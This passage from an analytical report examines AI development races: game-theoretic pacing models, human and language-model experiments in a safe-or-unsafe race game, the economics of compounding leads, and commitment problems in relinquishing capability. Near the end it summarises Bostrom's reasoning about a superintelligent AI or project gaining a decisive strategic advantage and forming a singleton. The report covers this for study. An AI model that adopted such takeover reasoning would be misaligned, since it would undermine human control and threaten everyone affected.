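The leader slows down if its lead is shorter than about 2.7 years and races if it is longer. If the lead is three years, the follower would need six years to catch up, and the leader's profit would shrink by 5 percent a year during that time. The benefit of joint pacing is too far off to make up for that loss. If the hazard is above 0.15, the leader slows down however long its lead is.

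Armstrong and colleagues find that being ahead makes a developer more careful, because the race in their model ends when one team wins. The leader can give up its whole advantage to take precautions and still win. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, by contrast, firms keep competing for customers, so a firm loses money whenever it gives up any of its lead. A company selling AI services is probably closer to Fudenberg and Koh's model, but a government that expects a decisive strategic advantage may think it is in the kind of race Armstrong and colleagues describe.

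### Hidden capabilities

The analysis so far assumes that each firm always knows its rival's capability. Fudenberg and Koh also consider firms that develop systems internally for a while before deploying them. Rivals see a new capability only when the firm deploys it, which is also when it starts to bring profit and danger. A firm can therefore break away from joint pacing and build a lead before its rival responds. If the delay is a year and the threshold rises at half of full speed, the firm gains a lead equal to half a year of full-speed work.

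This becomes more attractive as the delay grows. With a hazard of 0.06 in the example, joint pacing is an equilibrium only if the delay is at most about a year. With a hazard of 0.10, it can still be an equilibrium with a delay of almost six years. It is never an equilibrium if the hazard is below 0.05, and it can be one with any delay if the hazard is above 0.15.

Fudenberg and Koh suggest that outside evaluators working inside the companies could shorten the delay by reporting on systems before deployment. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned that openness can make a close race more dangerous, but in their model states choose their precautions once and cannot respond to what they later see. When firms can respond, openness helps deter them from secretly pulling ahead.

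### An experiment with human players

People may not behave like the firms in these models. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired participants online and asked each to run a company in a technology race. In every round, both players chose between Safe development, which moved them forward 1 step, and Unsafe development, which moved them 1.5. They could see each other's earlier choices and progress.

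Each round paid both players 1 unit if they both chose Safe and 2 units if they both chose Unsafe. If they chose differently, the Unsafe player got 2.4 units and the Safe player got 0.6. The game lasted at least five rounds and had a 20 percent chance of ending after the fifth and each later round, for an average of nine rounds. The player furthest ahead at the end won 100 units, worth £2, and players who tied shared the prize.

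The winner could then suffer a setback and lose everything earned in the race. The chance of a setback was the share of rounds in which the winner had chosen Unsafe, multiplied by a maximum risk of 10, 60 or 90 percent, depending on the group. In the 60 percent group, for example, a winner who had chosen Unsafe in half of the rounds faced a 30 percent chance of a setback. A player who lost the race faced no such risk and kept the payments from each round.

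These rules make a small lead very valuable. Suppose the game lasts nine rounds, the maximum risk is 90 percent and the opponent always chooses Safe. A player who also always chooses Safe gets 59 units. A player who chooses Unsafe once wins the whole prize, with a 10 percent chance of a setback, and can expect about 99 units. Further Unsafe choices would mostly add risk, so a leader has good reason to be careful until the opponent starts to catch up.

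Fernández Domingos and Han registered two main predictions in advance, and the data supported neither. They expected players to choose Safe more often at a maximum risk of 90 percent than at 60 percent, but both groups chose Unsafe about 56 percent of the time after the first round. In the 10 percent group, which they added later, the Unsafe rate was 64 percent. The researchers also expected players' attitudes to risk, which they measured beforehand with a choice of gambles, to predict Unsafe choices.

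The other findings are exploratory, meaning the researchers looked for them after seeing these results. The main regressions cover 2,888 choices by 338 participants from the second round onward. The best predictor of an Unsafe choice was the opponent's previous choice. A player's odds of choosing Unsafe were about 2.3 times as high if the opponent had just chosen it.

The evidence on race position is weaker than the paper's title suggests. Being further ahead reduced Unsafe choices mainly when both players had chosen Safe in the previous round. The table shows what the most detailed regression implies for a player who would otherwise have a 50 percent chance of choosing Unsafe.

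| Choices in the previous round | Chance of choosing Unsafe if one step further ahead |
|---|---|
| Both chose Safe | 43% |
| Player chose Safe, opponent chose Unsafe | 48% |
| Player chose Unsafe, opponent chose Safe | 54% |
| Both chose Unsafe | 55% |

The effect of a lead after two Safe choices is barely significant (p = 0.048), and it is not significant if the regression leaves out the player's first choice of the game. The evidence is stronger that the effect differs between players who have just chosen Safe and those who have just chosen Unsafe (p = 0.011). Regressions that ignore this difference show no clear effect of race position. A lead may therefore help a careful player stay careful, but there is little sign that it makes a reckless player switch to Safe.

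Winners also chose Unsafe more often than losers, by an average of 16 percentage points. The rules guarantee a difference in this direction, because both players start level and only Unsafe choices gain ground. Rendall and colleagues worry about the same kind of selection in real races, where those prepared to abandon safety may reach superintelligence first.

Nobody in the experiment could get ahead through better researchers or more chips, so every leader had already taken more risks than their opponent. A developer that leads because of its skill might behave differently. The setback in the game also harmed only the winner, whereas the disaster in Fudenberg and Koh's paper harms both firms, and players were competing for a few pounds over a few minutes. Selection for risk-taking affects the opponent's choices less, but even there the regressions cannot isolate the effect of one choice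 on the next.

### The same race with language models

Pham, Nguyen-Lam and colleagues (2026), in *Humans Are More Diverse*, repeated the game with language models as players. Fernández Domingos and Han were both part of the team. In two-player races, seven models chose Unsafe at very different rates over the first five rounds:

| Players | Unsafe choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-5-nano | 17% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 22% |
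| Claude Opus 5 | 33% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 54% |
| Humans | 56% |
| Three Gemini models | 73–83% |

People and models can have similar averages but behave differently. Individual people ranged from very cautious to very aggressive, while most models kept to a narrow set of patterns. The opponent's last choice was by far the best predictor of what people did next. It was also the best predictor for Claude Sonnet 5, but a poor one for GPT-5-nano, whose choices depended more on its position in the race.

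Pham and colleagues examined position more closely in races among three to five copies of the same model. With no description of the company's executive in the prompt, GPT-5-nano chose Unsafe 20 percent of the time when leading and 33 percent when last, which fits the idea that falling behind encourages risk. But when the prompt described an executive who was very willing to take risks, the order reversed, with 63 percent for leaders and 50 percent for those in last place. They suspect that this was selection again, because copies that often choose Unsafe are more likely to become leaders. With no description of the executive, GPT-5.4-nano chose Unsafe about 85 percent of the time in every position.

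The instructions affected choices much more than the race did. Changing the executive described in the instructions from the most cautious to the most daring raised the rate of Unsafe choices by 50 to 98 percentage points, depending on the model. People's own attitudes to risk had almost no relation to how they played.

It is also unclear how well the models understood the game. Pham and colleagues tested one small open model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, in detail. It recalled the rules correctly 97 percent of the time, but correctly worked out how a round changed the state of the race only 22 percent of the time and calculated expected payoffs correctly only 17 percent. More capable models may do better, but the choices models make are weak evidence about what companies would do. They do show that the rules of a race do not by themselves make every leader more careful or every follower more reckless.

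### A lead as time for safety work

A lead gives a developer time that it could spend on safety, even if it does not automatically make the developer careful. Greenblatt (2025), in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk*, ranks plans partly by how much of this time they provide. Plan A relies on strong international cooperation and provides about ten years. In Plan B, the American government secures one to three years. In Plan C, the leading company uses its own lead of two to nine months. In Plan D, a small team inside a company does what it can with little computing power.

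How much a few extra months can improve safety depends on how productive safety research is. Gan (2026) studies this in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, using a scenario like the one in his work on prizes. He asks whether a regulator can keep the hazard below a ceiling of about 1 percent a month without letting a rival overtake the leader. The AI Futures Project estimates that the leading country is four to eight months ahead, but that its closest rival would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. Gan therefore allows a 12-month delay, so development can take up to 30 months instead of 18.

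By the end, safety research must have cut the hazard to about one fifty-seventh of its unprotected level. At the productivity Gan assumes, this takes at least 17 months, even if the lab devotes all its computing power to safety. If research is less than 57 percent as productive as Gan assumes, no plan can meet both the ceiling and the deadline. If the allowed delay were only four months, research would have to be at least about 78 percent as productive as Gan assumes.

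In Gan's main plan, the lab uses its lead at the start, spending all its computing power on safety research before following its original development schedule several months late. Its computing power keeps growing, so it can follow that schedule and continue safety work. After a year's delay, the lab would have four times as many chips at each stage as it originally planned, so the same capability research would need one eighth of them instead of half. At the lowest productivity for which this plan works, the chance of catastrophe is 8 percent, compared with 75 percent at full speed. In the version that spends all the spare computing power on safety, customers lose 13 percent of the value they would have received over five years, including everything from the first two years.

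Nobody has measured how much a month of safety research reduces the chance of catastrophe, so these figures show what the argument requires and are not forecasts. Gan's model also has no rival that reacts to the delay. Fudenberg and Koh include such a rival, but in their model the safety threshold rises at the same rate whatever the firms do. A leader that could raise the threshold faster by using its own chips for safety research would have a stronger reason to slow down than the leader in their model.

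A developer may also want to save its lead for later. Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* advises a developer that takes these risks seriously to scale up its capabilities aggressively until AI has sped up AI research more than about threefold. Until then, most of its safety resources should go into preparation, such as better security and ways of getting AI to do safety research. It might turn to something like a long coordinated pause only after that. Gan's model gives some support to waiting, because later safety research may be more productive. But waiting leaves the earlier systems unprotected, and a late pause cannot undo a disaster that came before it.

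It is also uncertain whether a leader would use its lead to work on safety. *Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap*, a summary of plans for making advanced AI safe, assumes that a company one to twelve months ahead will lean towards proceeding and will accept a large risk of AI takeover to improve its chance of winning. Fear of a rival gaining a decisive advantage could easily produce such behaviour, and Rendall and colleagues think this fear could lead even otherwise responsible actors to cut corners.

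The argument for using a lead to work on safety justifies delay only until the rival would catch up, which is why Gan sets his deadline there. A leader that trusts its own precautions more than its rival's may be especially unwilling to delay any longer. Fudenberg and Koh's pacing goes further, because it requires the leader to let the follower catch up. A developer can therefore use months of its lead to be careful and still refuse to give up the lead.

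## How a lead grows or fades

How much a developer loses by letting a rival catch up depends on how its lead would otherwise have changed. It loses little by waiting if the rival would have drawn level within a year anyway, but if its lead would have kept growing, giving up a few months now could mean a much larger loss later.

### Forces that widen and narrow a lead

A lead can reinforce itself in several ways. AI that helps with AI research lets the developer with the best system improve fastest. A widely used system also produces data and experience that help its developer improve it and attract more users. Profits pay for chips and data centres that poorer rivals cannot afford. For now, most of the money for chips and data centres comes from investors rather than customers, according to *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* by Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026). A developer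 therefore needs investors to believe that its position will last.

Earlier technological leads did not last. *Decisive Economic Advantage*, an article introducing a report of the same name from the American research organisation RAND, describes how Britain lost its monopoly in machinery and the United States lost its dominance in semiconductors. Other countries copied the technology, and the leaders gained less and less from further improvements.

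AI developers can copy each other too. They read published research, study what a rival's model can do and sometimes train their own models on its answers, a method called distillation. Researchers take their knowledge with them when they change employers, as when former OpenAI staff founded Anthropic. Developers of open models publish the weights for anyone to download. Someone who stole the leader's unpublished weights would have its current system at once, but would still need chips to run it widely and skilled people to build the next one.

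Slow adoption weakens a lead by depriving the leader of data and revenue. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, nine in ten of whom said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the past three years. But the leader can stay ahead economically after losing its lead in technology if a follower's economy adopts AI even more slowly.

### A model of decisive economic advantage

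Sytsma's RAND report *Decisive Economic Advantage* (2026) combines these forces in a model of two competing economies. It uses the term "decisive economic advantage" for a regime in which economic feedback widens an early lead until followers cannot contest it. The term concerns only resources, unlike "decisive strategic advantage". Whether a much richer country could impose its will on the other would also depend on politics and military deterrence.

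The model tracks the gaps between leader and follower in AI quality, how widely they deploy AI, and hardware capacity. If investment responds slowly, the model also tracks the gap in other capital, such as factories. Together these gaps determine the gap in income. Sytsma measures all gaps as logarithms, so a gap that grows by equal steps puts the leader ahead by an ever larger multiple.

In the simplest case, hardware is plentiful and investment responds quickly. After any outside advantages have ended, two equations govern the lead:

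- yearly change in the technology gap = a × technology gap + b × deployment gap
- yearly change in the deployment gap = c × technology gap + d × deployment gap

The number a is negative if imitation closes the technology gap faster than the leader's AI-driven research widens it, and positive if the research widens it faster. The number b measures how strongly actors learn from deployment, and c measures how strongly better technology encourages deployment. In the simulations, d is always negative because markets fill up and followers adopt similar systems.

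The lead fades if both of these conditions hold:

a + d < 0 and a × d > b × c.

The second condition means that the forces closing each gap must outweigh the loop between technology and deployment. If either condition fails, the lead grows, however small it was at the start. A positive a breaks the second condition because it makes a × d negative. But the lead can also grow when a is negative, if deployment and learning reinforce each other strongly enough.

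One of Sytsma's examples has a = d = −0.15, b = 0.2 and c = 0.4. Here a × d is 0.0225 and b × c is 0.08, so with plentiful hardware the gaps would eventually double about every five years. But hardware is scarce in the example, and the leader can deploy AI only as fast as it adds capacity. Extra income pays for some new hardware, though not enough to sustain the loop, so the gaps eventually halve about every 32 years instead of growing.

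A shortage can also protect the leader. If the leader spends enough of its extra income on hardware and learns enough from using it, the gap in capacity widens and the follower remains too poor to close it. Slow investment in other capital delays this but doesn't prevent it.

### What the simulations show

Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, divided among head starts of 3, 6, 12 and 24 months and among economies with quick or slow investment. A 6-month head start means that the leader has outside advantages for six months before they begin to fade, not that the follower is six months behind. These advantages vary greatly in size. At most, two years of them leave the leader about seven times as far along on a given measure. The table shows the outcomes after 20 years, averaged over the two speeds of investment.

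| Head start | Gap fades | Gap grows, but stays under 100-fold | Income gap reaches 100-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | 22% | 36% | 42% |
| 6 months | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| 12 months | 20% | 29% | 51% |
| 24 months | 21% | 19% | 60% |

A longer head start makes extreme dominance more common but hardly changes how often the gap fades, because in the equations, whether a lead grows or fades depends on the strength of the feedback and not on the size of the lead. A 100-fold gap is a very demanding benchmark, since two economies that started level would need to differ in growth by about 26 percentage points a year for 20 years to reach it. When the gap grew but stayed under 100-fold, the leader ended up on average only 1.3 times as rich as the follower.

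The technology gap was self-reinforcing (a was positive) in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a 100-fold gap. Sytsma labels these runs an "intelligence explosion", though the label also covers quite weak feedback. Reinvestment in hardware was the main cause in 80 other runs, and the loop between deployment and learning was the main cause in only two. The runs with a positive a took about ten years on average to reach the 100-fold gap, and the others usually took longer.

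These shares depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for *a*, so they are not forecasts. Sytsma drew *a* at random from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five in eight runs had a self-reinforcing technology gap and were bound to diverge. Of those roughly 2,500 runs, 78 percent reached a 100-fold gap. Of the other 1,500 or so, about 56 percent faded and only about 5 percent reached a 100-fold gap.

The evidence for that range is thin. The lower end draws on studies of how fast research loses its value. To get the upper end, Sytsma assumed that automation would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy and that a quarter of the speed-up would stay with the leader. He used the full range from 0 to 1 for b and c because nobody has measured them for AGI. The model also assumes that AGI can replace human labour completely, that it never escapes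 control and that the strength of each feedback stays constant. Sytsma notes that if catching up became easier as the gap widened, the lead might settle at a very large but finite size.

### Acting before the gap widens

Sytsma also tested what a follower could do once the leader was five times as rich. "Denial" slows the leader's research and hardware expansion, for example through export controls. "Containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other markets. The table shows how often each response prevented a 100-fold gap within the 20 years, counting only runs that would otherwise have reached one.

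| Response | Technology gap reinforces itself | Technology gap tends to close |
|---|---|---|
| Weak denial | 3% | 30% |
| Medium denial | 6% | 68% |
| Strong denial | 12% | 93% |
| Weak containment | 0.3% | 10% |
| Medium containment | 0.6% | 15% |
| Strong containment | 0.8% | 19% |

Denial works well against a lead that depends on hardware and deployment, but much less well against one that depends on AI improving AI, where medium denial delays the 100-fold gap by about a year. The last column is based on only about 80 runs, but the difference is large.

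Sytsma concludes that acting early matters more than acting forcefully. This fits the runs with self-reinforcing technology, where strong denial succeeds about 25 percent of the time if it begins early, twice as often as when it begins at a fivefold gap. The other runs support the conclusion less clearly, because strong denial works about equally well across the earlier starting points, and a follower that has waited until the gap is fivefold can still gain a lot by choosing strong denial over medium.

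### Whether AI research already sustains itself

Much depends on how strongly AI speeds up AI research, so this effect is worth measuring directly. Cunningham and colleagues, economists whose lead author works at the AI evaluation organisation METR, define a "self-sustaining acceleration" as one that continues without any growth in outside inputs such as researchers and chips. They use "intelligence explosion" for a more extreme case, in which capabilities become infinite in a finite time.

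Cunningham and colleagues base their estimate on the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many tests of AI models into one score. At the rate they use, doubling algorithmic efficiency, which halves the computing power needed to train a model of a given quality, adds about 4.5 points to the index. The better models then help with research, but ideas also become harder to find. On past trends, research effort must double with each doubling of efficiency to keep progress from slowing. The 4.5-point gain must therefore roughly double research effort by itself, which requires each point to raise research productivity by about 15 percent.

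The best available estimate is that each one-point gain in a model's score raises engineers' productivity by about 9 percent. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025, when it was still doubtful that AI helped engineers. In a later survey, Anthropic's engineers estimated that using Claude made them four times as productive. Spread over 16 points and compounded, that gain gives the 9 percent. At this rate, a doubling of efficiency would raise research effort only about one and a half times, and progress would slow unless developers kept adding people and chips.

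Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely too high. Technical workers in a METR survey reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times, which would imply only 2 to 4 percent per point. But the 9 percent figure is an average over more than a year, and the benefit of each point is probably rising.

The threshold is uncertain too. Its calculation assumes efficiency triples each year, but one newer estimate that the economists cite puts the improvement at tenfold. If research effort had grown no faster than they assume, the tenfold figure would lower the threshold to under 8 percent, and the fourfold figure would be enough for a self-sustaining acceleration. But research effort has probably also grown faster, which would raise the threshold again. The calculation gives some reason to think the feedback is still too weak, but it cannot rule out that the threshold is close.

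Developers' own reports suggest that the feedback is growing stronger. Cunningham and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that its Mythos Preview model made better research decisions than people 64 percent of the time in April 2026, up from 50 percent for its models from 2025. Anthropic also reported that the code its engineers merged each day had grown about eightfold since 2024. OpenAI said in July 2026 that the share of its research computing power devoted to internal coding by AI had grown 100-fold in six months. These figures show that developers rely much more on AI, but they don't measure how much faster research has become. Writing more code doesn't necessarily lead to more discoveries, and the companies are reporting on their own products.

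Bottlenecks could stop an acceleration. AI may quickly improve some parts of model training and leave others unchanged, and a program that runs at half of its maximum efficiency can at most double its speed. Experiments also need chips. By one estimate, about 90 percent of the computing power that OpenAI used for research and development in 2024 went to experiments and other work outside its final training runs. New algorithms may bring their full benefit only in larger training runs, so a developer with the best ideas could still have to wait for hardware. The acceleration could also be limited to tasks whose results are easy to check, such as coding and mathematics, which would give the leader much better research tools without a matching advantage in the wider economy.

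The growth of a lead depends on how soon AI improvements speed up further research, as well as by how much. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (2026) models the delay between an improvement in AI and the resulting gain in research productivity. Evaluating, training and deploying a successor all take time. If the delay is long, a follower may have enough time to copy the first improvement before the leader benefits from it, even when the feedback is strong.

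A self-sustaining acceleration could widen the gap in capability between a leader and a follower without lengthening the lead in months. A follower with the same feedback could go through the same stages equally fast, a fixed time behind. But if progress became three times as fast, the same delay would correspond to about three times as large a difference in capability. Cunningham and colleagues warn that small differences in technical skill could turn into large differences in power this way. A leader that keeps its best research tools to itself could also lengthen its lead in months, even if its progress still depended on adding more people and chips.

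### The gaps between today's developers

Scores published in May 2026 by Epoch AI, the research institute behind the index, suggest that no developer had a large lead in released models at the time. First place changed hands four times between November 2025 and March 2026. Google's Gemini 3 Pro overtook OpenAI's GPT-5 in November, by 153.5 points to 150. OpenAI regained first place in December, lost it to Google in February and took it back in March. In April, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro reached 159.4, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 scored 156.2. The uncertainty range around each score is about ten points wide, so some of these changes may not reflect real differences.

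Chinese developers were further behind. The highest Chinese score among those models was 151.6, for Moonshot's Kimi K2.6 in April 2026. An American model had first passed that level about five months earlier. OpenAI's GPT-5.5, released three days after Kimi K2.6, scored almost 7 points higher.

Kimi K2.6 is also an open model, so its release gave the same capability to developers everywhere. In October 2025, Epoch AI estimated that the best open models trailed the most capable models by an average of three months, or about 7 points. Its estimate for the period since January 2026 was four months and 8 points. The difference is too small to show that closed models are pulling away, but open models show no sign of catching up.

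The delay is longer for some skills. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a page of the institute's findings, gives a lag of six to seven months in cyber capabilities as of October 2026, based on the Chinese model GLM-5.3. In a test of understanding photographs of furniture assembly, the lag was about seven months. These narrower results do not mean that the overall lag has grown since May. Even a model several months behind can be dangerous. GLM-5.3 turned published security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users had received the updates, for roughly $1,000 each.

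Public tests may make open models look better than they are, since developers can train for them. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on the forum LessWrong, compares public and private tests and finds that public ones understate the gap by almost a factor of two. That would turn a four-month lag into nearly eight. But people who run private tests often use outside companies to host Chinese models, and poor hosting can make the models perform worse.

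A lag measured in months can also understate the remaining gap in capability. *How far behind is open-source AI?* (2026) uses a different index, on which the open model GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June 2026. That score matched a closed model from only 3.4 months earlier, but the best closed model had already reached 60.

These comparisons leave out unreleased systems, which matter most if AI is speeding up research. They also leave out deployment and hardware. If a Chinese developer matched an American model but China had far fewer chips to run it on, the American economic lead could still grow.

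### Expecting a lead to fade or to compound

Suppose a leader is 8 points ahead and could make its systems safer by accepting a delay that would halve its lead. If the lead would otherwise halve every five years, the leader can expect to be 2 points ahead in ten years without the delay and 1 point ahead with it. If the lead would double every five years, the figures are 32 and 16. The leader gives up 4 points today in either case, but the loss after ten years is 1 point if the lead shrinks and 16 if it grows.

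A leader that expects its lead to fade has less to lose by slowing down, unless even a short lead would be decisive. It also has reason to use the lead soon. A company may release its best model quickly and sell as much as it can before competitors catch up, while a more cautious one may spend the remaining months on safety work. A government might be tempted to use a military advantage before it disappears.

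A leader that expects its lead to compound has more reason to reinvest and to protect the source of that growth. It may withhold its best system, so that rivals cannot learn from it, and use the system for its own research. It may also put off precautions that would slow it down, because early progress seems the most valuable. But it can be more patient about setbacks. In Sytsma's model, a growing lead that loses part of its size still keeps growing. A pause is riskier for the leader if it also stops the research and deployment that make the lead grow, especially if the follower carries on.

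A leader may find it hard to tell whether its lead is growing, stable or fading. A lead that compounds slowly can look much like a stable one for years, and an agreement or a new competitor could change its direction. The leader's choices may therefore depend more on what it expects than on the present trend. A developer whose lead is fading may still refuse to slow down if it expects AI research to become self-sustaining soon, because it would want to be ahead when that happens.

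## Why the holder of a lead may refuse to give it up

A leader that pauses keeps its systems, but one that relinquishes a capability falls back to the level of its rivals, or below it, and may never recover. Even a leader that knows its systems are dangerous may see this as worse than keeping them. The larger its lead, the more it gains by keeping the capability. It can give the capability up later, but once it does, it may be unable to get it back. It probably trusts itself more than it trusts its rivals. Its staff, investors and government agencies may profit from the capability, and people who have used power over others may fear what will happen to them without it. A rival could offer something in return, but once the leader has given up its advantage, the rival may have no reason to deliver.

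### A deal that both sides want

Suppose a leader and a rival are dividing everything at stake in AI, such as wealth, influence and security. If the leader keeps its capability, it gets 80 percent and the rival 20 percent, but there is a 15 percent chance of a disaster in which both lose everything. The leader can therefore expect 0.85 × 0.80 = 0.68 of the stakes, and the rival 0.85 × 0.20 = 0.17. The remaining 0.15 is the expected loss from a disaster.

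The leader can remove the danger by giving up the capability, and the rival promises to let the leader have 70 percent of the stakes if it does.

| Outcome | Leader | Rival |
|---|---|---|
| Leader holds on | 0.68 | 0.17 |
| Leader relinquishes, rival keeps its promise | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| Leader relinquishes, rival demands an equal split | 0.50 | 0.50 |

Both sides prefer the promised deal to the leader holding on. But after relinquishing, the leader cannot enforce the deal, and the rival can push the leader's share down to 50 percent. A leader that foresees this refuses, because holding on gives it 0.68 and relinquishing gives it 0.50. The rival then ends up with 0.17 instead of 0.30, so it would bind itself to the original deal if it could. Any other safe split that gives the leader between 68 and 83 percent is also better for both sides than holding on, but fails in the same way if the rival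 can reopen the bargain.

The leader would accept even 50 percent if the risk of disaster exceeded 37.5 percent, because holding, which is worth 0.80 × (1 − risk), would then be worth less than 0.50. If the risk is between 12.5 and 37.5 percent, the leader would take a binding 70/30 deal but reject an equal split, so its decision depends on how much it trusts the rival's promise. To accept the deal, it must be at least 90 percent sure that the rival will keep its word if the risk is 15 percent, but only 50 percent sure if the risk is 25 percent.

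### Why the promise is not credible

Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight. War is costly, so under very broad conditions there is a settlement that both sides would prefer to fighting. His first answer is that states have private information about their strength and resolve, and reasons to misrepresent it. His second is the commitment problem, in which a deal that would benefit all sides fails because one side will later have reason to break it and cannot bind itself to keep it.

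In Fearon's account of preventive war, a state in relative decline may attack a rising rival while it still has the advantage, even though both understand each other perfectly and neither wants war for its own sake. Fearon stresses that the declining state fears the peace it will have to accept once its rival is stronger, rather than a later attack. Likewise, an AI leader may refuse to give up capability because it expects worse terms on trade, territory or technical standards, even if it does not expect an invasion. *Will competition over advanced AI lead to war?*, an essay on the forum LessWrong, applies Fearon's reasoning to the period before one state develops superintelligence and concludes that there is a significant risk of pre-emptive war.

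Giving up a capability is closer to another of Fearon's cases, in which the thing conceded is itself a source of power. In 1939 the Soviet Union wanted some tiny islands in the Gulf of Finland, which Stalin seems to have thought necessary for the defence of Leningrad. The Finnish government refused, largely because it believed that Stalin would use the islands to press for more. The Winter War followed, although both sides clearly wanted to avoid it. Fearon says only that Stalin's inability to commit himself not to press for more may have led or contributed to the war, since hidden information also caused problems in the negotiations.

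Fearon compares states with two gunslingers in a town with no sheriff. Each prefers peace to a gunfight, but would most like to shoot the other in the back. People who deal with each other repeatedly can often cooperate by punishing anyone who cheats the next time they meet. The gunslingers can't do this, because the one who is cheated dies and cannot retaliate. In a pause in AI development, a developer that catches its rival cheating can usually respond by resuming work. But if a capability is decisive, a leader that gives it up while its rival secretly keeps a copy may have no chance to respond.

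### How far power must shift

*War as a Commitment Problem* (Powell, 2006) shows that the same mechanism underlies several of Fearon's cases, with bargaining failing when power shifts too far too quickly. In Powell's model, two sides divide a stream of benefits worth one unit in each period. Each side can secure a certain amount without the other's agreement, for example by going to war. In the AI example, the leader does this by keeping its capability.

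Take a weaker side that expects to become stronger. To reach a deal, it must offer the stronger side at least as much as that side can secure now. It can hand over at most the whole of the present period's benefits. It can also promise future benefits, but nobody will believe a promise that would leave it with less than it will then be able to secure for itself. If the most it can credibly offer is too little, the stronger side refuses. Powell writes this condition as an inequality. Bargaining fails when

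δ × W₂ − W₁ > B − (W₁ + S).

W₁ is what the weaker side can secure now, and W₂ is what it can secure from the next period on. S is what the stronger side can secure now, and B is the total value of the stream. δ, between 0 and 1, is the weight both sides give to a benefit that comes one period later. The left side of the inequality measures the shift in power. The right side is the bargaining surplus, the total the two sides gain by agreeing. A deal is impossible when the shift within one period is larger than the surplus.

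In the AI example, suppose the amounts are shares of the whole stream and both sides are very patient, so δ is close to 1. Relinquishing raises the share the rival can secure from 0.17 to 0.50, a shift of 0.33. The deal fails because the surplus is only 1 − 0.17 − 0.68 = 0.15, which is smaller than the shift. It could succeed if relinquishing raised the rival's share to no more than 0.32, because the leader would then keep at least the 0.68 it gets by holding.

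If the actors are less patient, with δ below 0.64, the rival can persuade the leader to give up the capability by giving the leader everything in the first period, before pushing it down to 50 percent. A rival that needed many years to exploit its new position could therefore compensate the leader in advance, but one that could exploit it within weeks would have little time to do so.

When patient states consider an ordinary war, the stronger one attacks if Δ × (1 − d) > d, where d is the fraction of the benefits that war would destroy and Δ is how much the weaker state's chance of winning is about to rise. If war would destroy 10 percent of the benefits, the stronger state attacks when that chance is about to rise by more than about 11 percentage points. If it would destroy half, no rise is large enough to make the stronger state attack. A large shared loss therefore makes agreement easier,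 just as a high risk of disaster makes it easier for the AI leader to agree.

It also matters whether the holder can concede in small pieces. Powell discusses a model of Fearon's in which two states bargain over territory, and each piece of land makes its owner slightly stronger. The states never fight, because the state that is losing ground always does at least as well by conceding a little more as by going to war. They may fight if one piece, such as a mountain pass, causes a sudden jump in power. If war destroys a fixed fraction d of the benefits, Powell finds that the jump must be at least d / (1 − d) to make war certain, which is again about 11 percentage points when d is 10 percent. A leader in AI could hand over chips a few at a time, but a model's weights would be much harder to divide, since part of a model may be useless and a full copy gives the recipient everything.

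Better information does not necessarily make a settlement more likely. Many theories of war assume that states would settle if they knew enough about each other. Powell objects that Britain became more certain about Hitler after he occupied the rest of Czechoslovakia in 1939, and more willing to fight him as a result. The leader in an AI race could likewise learn that its rival intended to exploit any concession.

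### How a larger lead raises the price

The leader can expect an equal split after relinquishing, regardless of how far ahead it was, but how much it gives up depends on the size of its lead. The table varies the share the leader gets by holding and leaves the rest of the example unchanged.

| Leader's share if it holds and no disaster occurs | Value of holding at a 15% risk | Risk above which it accepts an equal split |
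|---|---|---|
| 60% | 0.51 | 17% |
| 70% | 0.60 | 29% |
| 80% | 0.68 | 37.5% |
| 90% | 0.77 | 44% |
| 100% | 0.85 | 50% |

A leader that is only slightly ahead loses almost nothing by giving up its lead, but its rivals also have the least reason to ask for it then. Similarly, Fudenberg and Koh found that the leader in their model is willing to slow down only while its lead is fairly short.

Bostrom considers the extreme case of this reasoning in the chapter *A Decisive Strategic Advantage?* of *Superintelligence*. He asks whether a project with a decisive strategic advantage would use it to form a "singleton", a world order with a single decision-making agency at the global level. A singleton could be a democracy, a tyranny, a dominant AI or a set of global norms with effective enforcement, as long as it can solve all major global coordination problems.

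Bostrom argues that a project with a modest lead could make that lead permanent. Suppose a project needs nine months to get from human-level AI to a system that drives most of its own improvement, and three more months to reach strong superintelligence. If the closest rival is six months behind, the leader reaches strong superintelligence three months before the rival's system starts to drive most of its own improvement. The leader could then disable the competing projects.

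Whether a leading power would try to form a singleton depends partly on how much harm the attempt would do, which should fall as its superiority grows. Bostrom thinks an attempt at world conquest would have done almost unthinkable moral, economic, political and human harm even during the American nuclear monopoly. In his view, a country that could disarm all others at the press of a button, without hurting anybody or damaging anything, would be much more tempted. With still greater superiority, it might persuade other populations to lay down their arms voluntarily. Bostrom concludes that a power with superintelligence and a large enough advantage would be more likely to form a singleton than past powers were.

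He also gives several reasons why people might hold back:

- People and states gain less and less from additional resources. A state will not usually risk all its territory for a 10 percent chance of expanding it tenfold.
- Many people do not try to maximise anything. They may stop at an outcome that is good enough, refuse certain acts whatever the benefits, or behave as their social role requires.
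- Revolutions often fail to produce what their leaders promised, which makes people wary of irreversible steps that have no precedent.
- Conspirators have to fear each other. If 60 members of a group of 100 seize power from the other 40, then 35 of the 60 could exclude the remaining 25, and 20 of those 35 could exclude the other 15. All 100 may therefore have good reason to uphold the existing rules.

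Bostrom thinks these restraints might not bind a superintelligent AI that gained the advantage for itself. Even for people, they are mostly reasons not to *use* an advantage to take control. Some are also reasons not to give it up, since that would be irreversible and has few precedents too. A cautious government could easily decide to keep a capability that it has no intention of using to dominate anyone.

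### Keeping the choice open

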